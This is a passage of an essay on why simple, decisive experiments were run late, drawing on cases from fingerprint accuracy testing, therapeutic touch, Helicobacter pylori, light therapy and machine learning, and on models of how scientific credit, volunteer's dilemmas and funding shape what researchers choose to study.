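The same thing nearly happened again with progesterone, a hormone that protected the brains of injured animals. Two studies, each at a single hospital, suggested that it helped patients, but two large trials published in 2014 found no benefit.

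Ethics rules made a large trial harder to run. People with serious head injuries cannot give valid consent, so each hospital needed approval from a local committee, and the committees set different conditions. *Use of the Oxford Handicap Scale at hospital discharge* notes that some waived consent. Doctors needed this approval to give steroids to a random half of their patients, but not to give them to every patient as ordinary treatment. It is hard to say how much time the approvals added. Committees at 239 hospitals approved CRASH, which suggests that the rules made the trial slower and more expensive but not impossible.

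CRASH was therefore late, but it was not a cheap experiment, since no single research group could have run it as an ordinary project. Self-interest also explains little of the delay, because most doctors could have stopped using one old drug without losing income or standing. The better explanation is that they were confident in the treatment, and a trial of thousands of patients is a lot of work to check something that seems obvious.

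### A century of fingerprints

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, the mark a finger leaves on a surface, with a print taken from a known person. The examiner decides that the two came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Courts have accepted fingerprint evidence since the early twentieth century, but nobody published a large test of examiners' accuracy until 2011.

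Before then, people trusted fingerprints because they are permanent and apparently unique, because examiners were experienced, and because courts had long accepted the evidence. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* lists these reasons, but none of them shows how often examiners make mistakes. Even if every finger is unique, a smudged partial print from one finger can look like part of another. Experience helps only if examiners find out when they are wrong, and in real cases they seldom do, because nobody knows for certain who left the print.

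Some examiners claimed that the method had a "zero error rate" as long as an experienced person applied it properly. No mistake could count against this claim, because any mistake would mean that the examiner had not applied the method properly. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey of 183 forensic examiners from several disciplines, some of whom said that a false match was impossible in their field. When the researchers asked for the source of their estimates, 79 per cent could not give one, and only 12 people could name an article or study.

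Confidence began to weaken after well-known errors such as one in 2004, when FBI examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. In 2009, the US National Academies published a report on forensic science that stressed how little anyone knew about the accuracy of such methods and called for basic research. The report made the lack of evidence much harder for courts and laboratories to ignore. It helped prompt the 2011 study, as did an FBI committee that reviewed fingerprint comparison after the Mayfield error and recommended more research in 2006.

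#### What the test found

Bradford Ulery, Austin Hicklin and colleagues published the 2011 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their team came from the research organisation Noblis and the FBI Laboratory. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744 pairs for which the researchers knew the right answer.

When the prints came from different people, examiners wrongly declared a match about 0.1 per cent of the time, and five examiners made all of these errors. When the prints came from the same finger, examiners wrongly said they did not match 7.5 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent of examiners made this mistake at least once. A false match can convict an innocent person, while a false exclusion can clear a guilty one. The examiners were volunteers who knew they were in a study, so the rates in casework could differ.

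About seven months later, the same team gave 72 of the examiners 25 pairs each that they had already seen. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) report in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* that the examiners repeated 90.1 per cent of their exclusions and 89.1 per cent of their matches, which means they changed roughly one match in nine. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive", which is much less serious than a reversal.

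Results for fingerprints do not necessarily apply to other marks. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a later study that tested 226 examiners on palm prints and found 0.7 per cent false matches and 9.5 per cent false exclusions.

#### Could someone have done it in 1930?

A basic test needs only fingerprints of known origin and examiners willing to compare them, and police forces had both by 1930. The 2011 researchers also had a newer tool, a very large computer database, which they searched for non-matching prints that looked alike. Without such close pairs, an earlier test would have been easier than real casework and would have made false matches look even rarer. But it could still have measured false exclusions, which were common enough in 2011 that testing a few dozen examiners would have revealed them.

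Forensic examiners had an incentive not to measure their error rates, because defence lawyers could use the results in court. Prosecutors had no reason to want the measurements either. Defence lawyers would have liked to have them, but could not make examiners take a test. This argument is mostly inferred from who stood to gain, rather than based on records of examiners refusing tests out of fear.

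If fear of the answer delayed the work, that fear was largely misplaced. The test disproved the claim of zero error but supported the more modest claim that trained examiners rarely declare a false match. After 2009, the lack of a measured error rate was probably a bigger danger to the profession than a small error rate would have been. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, a 2025 review, describes a growing body of research on fingerprint examination and notes that much of the wider work dates from after the National Academies report.

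### A school project on therapeutic touch

The FBI Laboratory eventually helped test its own profession, but a nine-year-old girl ran the equivalent test of therapeutic touch, which its practitioners never ran themselves.

In therapeutic touch, the practitioner moves their hands a few centimetres above the patient's body, usually without touching it, to feel a "human energy field", and then tries to correct disturbances in that field. Dolores Krieger, who taught nursing at New York University, devised the practice in the early 1970s. By the late 1990s, nurses were using it in at least 80 North American hospitals, and its supporters said more than 100,000 people had been trained in it.

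All of this depended on practitioners being able to feel the field. Rosa, Rosa and colleagues (1998), in *A Close Look at Therapeutic Touch*, collected 853 reports that discussed or mentioned the practice and found no attempt to test this ability. A University of Colorado panel had reviewed the research in 1994 and concluded that nobody had "even any ideas about how such research might be conducted".

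Emily Rosa designed the test for her fourth-grade science fair:

1. The practitioner sits behind a tall screen and puts both hands through holes at the bottom, palms up. A towel over the arms prevents peeking.
2. Rosa flips a coin to choose the left or right hand.
3. She holds her own hand 8 to 10 centimetres above the chosen one and says "Okay".
4. The practitioner says which hand is closer to hers, taking as long as they like.

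She tested 21 practitioners with one to 27 years of experience. In 280 trials they were right 123 times, or 44 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and someone who could feel the field reliably should score close to 100. The first series, in 1996, gave 47 per cent, according to MUSC's *Therapeutic touch fails to detect 'human energy fields'*, so the second must have given about 41. More experienced practitioners did not do significantly better.

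The sample was large enough to test the claim. Guessing would produce 140 right answers on average, and the score would fall within about 16 of that 19 times out of 20. The actual score of 123 was slightly below this range, which makes even a weak ability to choose correctly very unlikely. Rosa knew where her hand was, which a stricter design would have avoided, but any accidental hints from her would most likely have raised the score.

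#### Who would agree to a test

The experiment needed a towel, some cardboard and a coin. By comparison, researchers at the University of Alabama received a $335,000 federal grant to compare real and sham therapeutic touch on burn patients. They found differences in three of seven subjective measures, and none in how much pain medication the patients asked for.

Krieger came close to the right question. She claimed in a pilot study that four blindfolded men with severed spinal cords could tell where the nurse's hands were in their energy fields. A researcher who thought of blindfolding patients could probably have thought of blindfolding nurses, so lack of imagination is not a very good explanation for the delay.

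Access to practitioners mattered more. In 1996 the magician James Randi's foundation offered $742,000 to anyone who could detect a human energy field under similar conditions. Rosa and colleagues report that only one person tried, and she failed. Yet 21 of the 25 practitioners whom Rosa's family contacted agreed to help with a child's science-fair project. Practitioners could refuse sceptics, and nearly all did, but a child did not seem much of a threat. This is better evidence for self-interest than anything in the fingerprint case, though some practitioners may simply have disliked Randi or never heard of his offer.

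The work might have gone no further than the science fair. It reached the medical journal *JAMA* after word spread and the television programme *Scientific American Frontiers* showed it, according to Relias Media's *Study by Nine-Year-Old Debunks Therapeutic Touch, Stirs Controversy*. Her co-authors were not neutral. Her mother belonged to the National Council Against Health Fraud, and Stephen Barrett worked for Quackwatch, a group that campaigns against dubious medicine. Their conclusion that professional use of therapeutic touch was unjustified went beyond the experiment, which did not measure whether patients felt better.

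Cynthia Poznanski Hutchison of Healing Touch International, which promotes a related practice, replied that feeling the field "is simply not a requirement" for a practitioner. Science-Based Medicine's *Quackery is quackery even if it seems harmless* quotes her as adding that what happens in the practitioner's mind and heart matters far more than any sensation in the hands. This defense gave up the part of therapeutic touch that Rosa had tested, even though standard guides made feeling for changes with the hands the second of its three steps.

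The test was therefore decisive for some audiences but not others. A success would have astonished scientists, and the failure gave hospitals a clear reason to drop the practice. But many practitioners could accept the score and keep practicing. Twenty years later, *Therapeutic Touch Redux* found energy therapies still in use.

### How a large negative study closed a question

For most of the twentieth century, doctors believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, but researchers reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs in 1938 and 1940. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer tried to settle the matter by examining 1,140 samples of stomach lining. He found no spiral bacteria and concluded that earlier researchers had seen contaminating bacteria from the mouth, which multiplied only after death or near ulcers.

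Palmer had not used a silver stain, which turns these bacteria black and makes them much easier to see. Readers should have been suspicious that he found none in such a large sample, though its size probably made the result more convincing. The pathologist Robin Warren later found the bacteria in about a third of stomach samples. If a third of Palmer's samples also contained them, and his method detected them only one time in twenty, he should still have seen about nineteen cases. Finding none suggests that his method could hardly detect the bacteria.

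Palmer had plenty of samples but used the wrong stain, so more samples would not have helped him. His error was nearly the reverse of the one in the steroid trials, which used a suitable method on too few patients. He needed a positive control, a test of the method on something known to contain what the researcher is looking for. Suitable material existed, since the 1938 report had described the same kind of bacteria in rhesus monkeys. The two failed attempts to cross bacteria before Lederberg had a similar weakness, because neither could have detected a rare exchange of genes.

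After Palmer, researchers seldom mentioned the bacteria except as curiosities. In the following years Susumu Ito, an anatomist at Harvard, made some of the first detailed descriptions of the stomach lining, but even his work did not reopen the question. Palmer's paper was probably not the only reason, since most doctors already believed what he found, and people rarely repeat a large study that gives the expected answer.

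Warren saw the bacteria in Perth in 1979, in a sample from a patient with an inflamed stomach. He recalls in *Reminiscences on Helicobacter pylori* that it was then a "known fact" that bacteria could not grow in the stomach. His colleagues challenged him to find more cases if he thought they mattered. He started looking at every stomach sample he received, and usually found the bacteria along with some inflammation.

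Warren and the physician Barry Marshall then grew the species now called *Helicobacter pylori* and argued that it caused most ulcers. The papers in Warren's 1999 thesis include a double-blind trial of whether ulcers return after treatment removes the bacteria, and a seven-year follow-up of patients. The two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

The delay was 25 years if it starts with Palmer, and about 40 if it starts with the 1938 report. It lasted as long as it did because people thought Palmer had already looked. Flexible endoscopes gave pathologists many more good samples in the 1970s, which helped Warren, but a shortage of material was not the main problem, since Palmer had 1,140 samples. Self-interest is also a poor explanation here, because nobody in the 1960s had much to gain by avoiding a stain, and Warren could do the work during his ordinary job.

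### More light for winter depression

Some people become depressed every winter, a condition called seasonal affective disorder. The usual treatment is half an hour a day in front of a light box that gives 10,000 lux (a unit for how much light falls on a surface). Direct sunlight can be ten times as bright. Many patients improve with this treatment, but some do not.

One of them was the wife of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory. Her depression lifted during a winter trip to sunny Chile, so he reasoned that she might need more light than a light box provides. He hung 130 LED bulbs in their home for about $600. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) says her symptoms mostly went away the first winter and partly the second, when she spent more time away from the lights. He had searched for a published study of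 the idea and found none.

The book reviewed in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) asks when an outsider should expect to find something that experts have missed. The pessimistic answer is that a good, easy idea would already be in use. The review compares such an idea to a $20 bill that has supposedly lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week. Tabarrok had noticed the same suspicion about ideas that come late.

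Yudkowsky replies that this reasoning works only where somebody gains by taking the unused opportunity. A trader who spots a wrong share price can make money by correcting it. A psychiatrist who shows that ordinary bulbs help depressed people has no comparable reward, and may find it easier to win grants and publish papers with other work. Yudkowsky calls a field inadequate at producing some benefit if cheap ways to produce it remain unused, even if everyone in the field is competing hard for something else. One generous person can sometimes fix this, but it is much harder if researchers and funders both need a reason to change, because neither can do the work without the other.

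#### Had nobody tried it?

The history of light therapy supports only part of Yudkowsky's claim. The psychiatrist Norman Rosenthal's early treatment used 2,500 lux for five or six hours a day, according to the 2024 review *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D in Prevention and Treatment*. That is at least 12,500 lux-hours (brightness multiplied by time), whereas half an hour at a modern light box gives 5,000. Yudkowsky estimated that his home had about 2,000 lux, which would give 20,000 lux-hours over ten hours. Lux-hours may not be the right measure of dose, but by that measure his idea was close to the original treatment.

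Bright rooms were also already in use. In Sweden, most patients who received light therapy sat in one at a clinic. *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder* (2008) reports a randomised trial comparing this treatment with a waiting list. The untested part was lighting a patient's home that brightly for most of the day. Yudkowsky bought a used academic book on the disorder for six dollars to check for earlier work. He found none, but still would not bet at odds far from even that nobody had tried it.

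There was also a scientific reason to doubt that more light would help. Meesters, Dekker and colleagues found in *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light* (2011) that a dim light with extra blue worked as well as 10,000 lux. They suggested that the relevant cells in the eye might already respond as strongly as they can at the usual brightness, in which case more light would do nothing.

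That trial also shows which tests tend to find a sponsor. Philips Lighting staff co-wrote the paper, and a company can sell a lamp with a special colour. Anyone can buy ordinary bulbs, so a manufacturer that paid to test them would help its competitors as much as itself. One example does not prove that the lack of a sponsor caused the delay. The price of bulbs may have mattered as much, because LEDs bright and cheap enough for a whole home were fairly new when Yudkowsky bought his.

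#### The trial

Fabienne Sandkühler, Jan Brauner and colleagues published a randomised trial with 62 participants in 2022. One group spent six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home, and the other used a 10,000-lux light box for 30 minutes a day. Both groups improved by similar amounts.

In *Paper is published*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sandkühler credits *Inadequate Equilibria* with inspiring the study and thanks Yudkowsky for helping to find the money. She also credits David Chapman, whose post *MORE LUX* on the blog Meaningness explains how to build a 90,000-lumen light for a desk. So a community of interested readers sponsored the study, with no lighting company or medical charity behind the idea.

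The trial showed that people could use the treatment at home and that it seemed to work about as well as the standard one. Some patients may prefer it because they can move around the room and do other things. The trial did not show that more light works better, although that idea was the reason for trying the treatment.

It did not rule that out either. With 31 people in each group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.7 standard deviations. *BioClock* puts the whole advantage of light therapy over a placebo at between 0.6 and 1.08 standard deviations. So the bright rooms could have been considerably better than the boxes, and the trial would probably have missed it. The trial also had no placebo group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come from patients' expectations or the approach of spring.

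A reader of Sandkühler's post pointed out that only six of the data points came from rooms with at least 2,000 lux, the level in Yudkowsky's home. People in those rooms seemed to improve more on average, but six data points are far too few to draw a conclusion. The comparison also doesn't show whether bright rooms help people whom a light box hasn't helped, which was the problem Yudkowsky was trying to solve.

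Detecting an advantage half as large would take about 250 patients. In August 2025, Giordano, Longo and colleagues in Ancona, Italy, published *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, a plan for another trial of all-day light at home. They will use a curved reflector to produce parallel rays like the sun's, and they predict that their patients will improve more than patients with light boxes.

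## How do credit and funding steer researchers away from cheap tests?

A psychiatrist who tested ordinary light bulbs on depressed patients would have spent months on the work, and most of the benefit would have gone to patients and other doctors. Many cheap tests likewise benefit other people more than the researcher who runs them.

Suppose a test takes a researcher 1 unit of effort and has a 10 per cent chance of a striking result. A striking result earns the researcher 8 units of credit, meaning publications, job offers and reputation, while a null result earns nothing. The field gains 50 units from a striking result and 2 from a null one, because a null result saves other people from trying the same thing.

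researcher's expected credit = 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8

field's expected gain = 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8

The researcher declines because the expected credit is worth less than the effort of running the test, although the field would have gained almost seven times the value of that effort. If a null result earned even a quarter of a unit of credit, the researcher's expected credit would rise to just over 1 unit and the test would be worth running. But researchers also compare a test with their other projects. If routine work earns 1.5 units for the same effort, a null result has to earn nearly 0.8 units for the test to match it.

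The null results contribute 1.8 of the field's 6.8 units, which is more than the whole test costs. Employers and journals that give no credit for null results especially undervalue decisive experiments, because even the null results of those experiments change what people believe or do.

### Waiting for someone else

If several people could run the test, each may hope that another will. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) and connected it to "diffusion of responsibility", the finding by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others could help instead.

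In the game, n people each want a test done. The result is worth b to every one of them, and running the test costs c, which is less than b, to anyone who runs it. They all decide at once, without knowing what the others will do. Suppose that each person waits with the same probability, q. An equilibrium is a value of q at which nobody would gain by behaving differently:

1. Someone who runs the test gets b − c for certain.
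2. Someone who waits gets b unless the other n − 1 people all wait too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). Waiting is therefore worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average.
3. People will choose at random only if both options are worth the same. Setting b − c equal to b(1 − q^(n−1)) gives q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).
4. The chance that all n people wait is qⁿ, which is

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the test costs a fifth of what its result is worth to each person, the chance that nobody runs it is 0.04 for two people, 0.09 for three and about 0.17 for ten, even though the result is worth fifty times the test's cost to the group of ten as a whole. About half the time, two or more of the ten run it and duplicate the work.

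In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, the economist Ted Bergstrom (2012) showed that larger groups are still more likely to fail to get a job done when only one of the volunteers has to do it, so duplicated work is not the cause. But *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) shows that a larger group can be more likely to succeed if volunteers greatly reduce the burden on one another, provided that burden is low enough.

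The main limit of Diekmann's game is that people play it only once. With these numbers, the chance that nobody runs the test never exceeds 20 per cent. If ten people chose afresh and independently each year, the chance that the test was still undone after three years would be about 1 in 200. But people who know they can act next year have more reason to wait. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied versions in which players can see whether anyone has acted yet and must decide how long to wait.

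A rough calculation shows how long that might take. Suppose people discount future benefits at a rate r per year. Waiting a little longer saves someone the cost c if another person acts in the meantime, but it also postpones the benefit. In equilibrium the two effects balance, and the average wait before anyone runs the test is

((n − 1)/n) × c / (r(b − c))

With a discount rate of 5 per cent and a test that costs a fifth of its value to each person, the average wait before someone runs it is 2.5 years with two people and 4.5 years with ten. If the test costs 2 per cent of that value, the wait with ten people is about four months. So waiting for others can delay a moderately costly test for years, but it cannot explain a long delay for a very cheap one unless the result is also worth little to each person who could run it.

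The game also assumes that people are identical and can't talk to one another, but scientists can agree on who will do what. It fits best when many people know that a test is wanted, as with the tests that AI safety researchers proposed in 2019 for AI systems that learn unintended goals. The game also leaves out credit. If the credit for running a test is worth more than the resources needed to run it, researchers have no reason to wait and will race to run it first.

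### Races for big problems

Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, modelled such a race. (Carl Bergstrom is a biologist, not the economist above.) Scientists choose between their everyday work and a problem that everyone agrees is important. The first to solve it gets credit V and the others get nothing. A scientist who joins the race expects to gain

(V − xd) × h/H − F

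where d is the difficulty of the problem, x is the value of the everyday work a scientist gives up, and F is the cost of getting started. The scientist's own skill, staff and equipment add up to h, and H is the total for everyone in the race.

In one example from the model, Alice has an h of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. The prize is 20, the difficulty 5, the value of other work 1 and the starting cost 4. If only Alice and Bob race, Alice expects to gain 6 and Bob 1. Carol would expect to lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. In general, the model predicts that the scientists with the most resources will race and the rest will carry on with their usual work.

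Competition for credit can draw too many or too few researchers to a problem for society's good. Some of the credit an extra researcher gains would otherwise have gone to a rival, but society gains from the extra researcher only if the answer comes sooner, so too many can join. Too few will join if scientists get little credit for work that society badly needs.

A cheap test is easy and has a low starting cost, so by this formula several people should rush to run it if it earns much credit at all. If everyone knows about a cheap test and nobody runs it, the likely reason is that it earns almost no credit. The model applies only when everyone already knows that a problem matters, so it doesn't help with questions whose importance few people have noticed, such as whether bacteria exchange genes.

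Researchers may also leave a problem unfinished because too little credit remains. In another of the examples, two microbiologists want to know how an infection spread from songbirds to ducks. The first stage, finding the mutations, earns 60 units of credit. The second, working out how the mutations act, earns 30. If the second stage takes slightly more resources to start, the weaker researcher leaves after the first stage, whoever publishes it. With these numbers, solving the whole problem takes about 5 per cent longer on average than if neither could publish until both stages were done. The delay is small here, but follow-up checks on a published finding are often like that second stage, with less credit left to earn.

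### Why failure looks like laziness

Scientists can usually judge a distant colleague only by results. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argue in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* that this alone is enough to make research too cautious. If a project produces nothing, the researcher may have tried something bold or may not have worked very hard. To encourage hard work, the scientific community must reward published results more than failures, but this also penalises people who take risks.

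In their main example, each researcher chooses a level of effort e and a level of risk r, both between 0 and 1. The chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), and a publishable result is worth r on average, so average output is

e × r × (1 − r)

Output is highest, at 0.25, when effort is 1 and risk is one half. But researchers dislike effort and uncertain livelihoods, and the reward system that suits them best produces about 0.203, 19 per cent less. A planner who cared mainly about output could reach 0.25 by giving much larger rewards for major discoveries, but the researchers would be worse off. If the community could see how hard people worked, it could give everyone who made the effort the same reward, and nobody would have a reason to avoid risk.

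Gross and Bergstrom could not prove that this happens in every version of their model, though a second, more realistic example gave the same pattern. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Stephen Curry questions the starting assumption that scientists who take greater risks are more likely to make important discoveries.

A more serious limit for cheap tests is that each researcher in the model has only one project. In practice, a researcher can run many week-long tests and lose only a week on each failure. Twenty tests that each have a 10 per cent chance of a striking result give an 88 per cent chance of at least one. Fear of failure is therefore a better explanation for avoiding a risky three-year project than for avoiding a cheap test. But running many tests only makes the total credit more predictable, without raising the average credit per test. The researcher in the opening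 example would still expect 16 units of credit from twenty tests that cost 20.

Caution can also spread without anyone choosing it. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor simulated competing laboratories. In her model, successful laboratories pass on their way of working, so the approach that earns credit most reliably gradually spreads. Across 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, risk-taking won more often as the payoff for a risky success grew.

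### What biomedical researchers choose

None of these models establishes how cautious scientists really are. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues tried to measure this using millions of biomedical articles. They treated each molecule as a point in a network and linked two molecules when an article studied them together. They counted a link as conservative if the molecules were already close in the network and risky if they were distant.

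The science writer Philip Ball reports in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that the articles ran from 1976 to 2010, and that the team described researchers' choices with five quantities, such as how strongly researchers preferred well-connected molecules. That preference grew over the period. The team then simulated thousands of other strategies on a supercomputer and counted how many experiments each needed to uncover a given share of the network. Unlike the researchers' choices, the most efficient strategies became more adventurous as the field matured.

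Three members of the team used the same kind of network in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013). UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports that researchers were six times as likely to repeat a known link as to create a new one, a ratio that held steady for 25 years. Articles with new links got more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. The team concluded that the extra citations were too few to make up for the greater risk of not publishing at all.

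This is good evidence that biomedical researchers cluster around familiar molecules, but weaker evidence that they neglect decisive tests. The measure rewards new links, so, as Ball points out, it gives no credit for working out how a known drug acts. It would also count carefully checking a widely held belief as repetition, so a test of parity or of steroids for head injury would have looked unadventurous.

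### Genes that nobody studies

A similar pattern appears in research on human genes, where it is easier to check whether neglected topics were worth studying. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 sources of data on human genes. Genes reported by 1991 made up 16 per cent of the total but received 49 per cent of the attention in the 2015 literature.

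The team trained a statistical model to predict the number of publications on each gene from properties such as the gene's length and how active it is in different tissues. The model ranked genes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect ranking). Fifteen properties accounted for nearly all of its predictive power, and scientists had suspected that all fifteen made a gene easier or harder to study with older methods. Researchers seem to have started with the genes that were easy to study and kept studying them.

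Funding showed the same pattern. A similar model predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health had spent on each gene with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 pieces of information about links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease information alone gave a correlation of 0.43. Even the agency's grants for exploratory research showed the same imbalance.

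Stoeger and colleagues found that the best-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied ones to show signs of medical or biological importance, but received far more attention than that difference would justify. About 27 per cent of genes had never had a full publication of their own. For 83 per cent of those, or more than a fifth of all genes, databases already held results that could help someone plan an experiment.

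*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro et al., 2024) looked for the stage at which researchers drop understudied genes. In 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once, researchers found significant changes in 18,295 genes. The studies' titles and abstracts named 161 of these, mostly well-studied ones. Later articles that cited the studies named 692. The limited space in an abstract does not explain why researchers kept choosing familiar genes.

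Citation data do not support the idea that researchers neglect less-studied genes for fear of losing credit. Since 2001, articles on less-studied genes have typically received more citations than articles on popular ones. Among large-scale studies like the 148, a gene's popularity made no significant difference to citations. However, citation counts leave out projects that failed before publication, and Stoeger and colleagues warn that work on little-studied genes may still be a career risk for junior scientists.

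Convenience is a better-supported explanation. Richardson and colleagues tested 23 yes-or-no properties of genes, and the most informative was whether researchers could order a ready-made plasmid, a ring of DNA used to study the gene, from a shared collection. Researchers make more tools for popular genes, which makes those genes easier to study. Research from early in the pandemic provides a little more evidence for convenience. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that researchers mostly ignored genes that large-scale studies had linked to the disease, unless scientists had already studied them heavily. A useful discovery about COVID-19 would presumably have earned plenty of credit in 2020, so a lack of reward probably doesn't explain the pattern, although researchers had only a few months to follow up new leads.

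Most neglected genes are like magnesium diboride before 2001 in that each is one candidate among thousands, and a null result for any one would interest few people. These studies show how researchers fall into habits, but neglecting a gene is different from neglecting a decisive experiment.

### Grants and undone science

Researchers who want to do unusual work also need approval from grant reviewers. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers reviewed studies of research funding and concluded that funding is biased against risky science, partly because funders want quick results and rely on publication and citation counts.

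Averaging reviewers' scores can add to the bias. If three reviewers each give a safe proposal 7 out of 10, it beats an unusual proposal that gets 10, 8 and 2, which averages 6.7, even though two of the three preferred the unusual one. *Choose Your Moments* describes an experiment in which active biomedical researchers chose between hypothetical proposals and, unlike the funding agencies, did not go by the average alone.

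A laboratory can use existing money to pay for a test that costs a few hundred dollars, and applying for a grant would probably take longer than running the test. Funding affects cheap tests mainly through what researchers need to show to win their next grant. Quick null results don't help them the way a list of publications does. Machine-learning researchers are in a similar position if they can get a conference paper for a new method but not for checking an old one.

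Sometimes the people who want a test are not scientists. In a 2010 article, the sociologists Scott Frickel, David Hess and colleagues wrote about "undone science", research that some group says is needed but that the people who set research agendas ignore or don't fund. The group is often a social movement or local community, and it may have little influence over universities, companies or government agencies.

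Gwen Ottinger studied people living near refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana who thought the air was making them ill. They had few measurements to show regulators, so they collected their own samples with cheap plastic buckets fitted with a bag and a valve. A bucket captures a few minutes of air, which makes it good at catching a sudden release of gas. But official limits applied to averages over much longer periods, so regulators could accept that a sample was accurate and still say that it did not show a violation.

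Research on undone science consists mostly of case studies like this one, which show that such gaps exist but not how common they are. A group's demand for a test is also weak evidence that the test would be informative, because people may ask for research they expect to support their side.

### What the same incentives do well

Competition for credit can spread scientists sensibly across problems, because each has a smaller chance of winning credit on a crowded problem. Bergstrom and colleagues cite work by Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren showing that even seemingly unfair habits, such as giving famous scientists extra credit, can help keep too many people from choosing the same attractive problem. Kleinberg and Oren also found cases in which no way of assigning credit produces the best division of labour.

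Rewarding results also gives people a reason to work. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a researcher who earned the same salary regardless of results would make no effort. Real scientists are also motivated by curiosity, but if a field rewarded every attempt equally, it would be hard to tell careful failures from careless ones.

This makes it harder to fix the problem in the opening example by rewarding null results. If every null result earned a quarter of a unit, a careful test would be only just worth running, but a sloppy test that took a tenth of a unit to run and could never find anything would earn two and a half times what went into it. Palmer's search for stomach bacteria shows how much damage a bad null result can do.

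Registered Reports are one attempt to reward only careful tests. Reviewers judge a study's design before anyone runs it, and the journal agrees to publish the result whatever it is. Gross and Bergstrom think this could protect researchers who get a null result, but point out that colleagues must also approve the idea in advance. Telegdi's senior colleagues, who opposed his test of parity, might well have turned down the design.

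## Has machine learning been slow to run easy tests of its own methods?

Machine learning researchers rarely need anyone's approval to run a test. Much of the software is free, the standard data sets are public, and a small experiment takes a few hours on one rented chip. Yet the field has run several easy experiments late, which suggests that cost and permission are not the main obstacles. Three of the best-known experiments tested methods or beliefs that many researchers already relied on.

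### Networks that memorise random labels

A network with more parameters than training examples could in principle memorise every example and then fail on new ones, but large image-recognition networks did well on new pictures. Until 2016, researchers usually explained this by saying that either the networks' structure or regularisation kept them from memorising. Regularisation is a group of techniques that discourage memorising, for example by penalising large parameter values.

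Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by making the labels meaningless:

1. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks.
2. They gave each training picture a random label, which it kept throughout training.
3. They trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels.
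4. They measured accuracy on the training pictures and on new ones.

The researchers expected training to stall or slow down badly because the random labels left nothing to learn. Instead, a network with 1.6 million parameters learned the random label of every training picture. On new pictures it scored 9.78 per cent, about the same as guessing. With true labels and no regularisation, the same network scored 100 per cent on the training pictures and 85.75 per cent on new ones. Regularisation raised the score on new pictures to about 89 per cent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network learned 95 per cent of about a million random labels.

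This upset several theories at once. One of them relied on a quantity called Rademacher complexity:

R = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, h is any function the network can represent, and each σᵢ is a coin flip worth +1 or −1. R measures how well the network can fit random labels. If R is near 0, theory guarantees that the network will do nearly as well on new examples as on the training examples. The experiment implied that R was close to 1, where the theory guarantees nothing. Other theories relied on "uniform stability", which measures how much one example can affect the trained network. This measure does not depend on the labels, so it could not distinguish the network that had learned something from the one that had only memorised. Regularisation could not be the main explanation either, because the networks did well without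 it.

The test was decisive, since a network that failed to fit random labels would have supported the older theories. The formula for R comes close to describing the experiment, and theorists had been using it since the early 2000s. They mostly used it to prove results about simpler models, which may be why few thought of measuring R on a large network.

Ten years later the question is still open. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the same puzzle, that these networks can fit almost anything yet generalise well.

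### Pictures of what a network looks at

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a tiny model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so a model with different weights gives a different map. Later methods, such as guided backpropagation in 2014, altered the calculation to get sharper maps.

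The maps often outlined the bird or the dog in the photograph, which made them convincing. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, checked whether they depended on what the network had learned:

1. Compute a map for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
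4. Compare each new map with the original, for instance by checking whether the pixels still come in the same order of importance.

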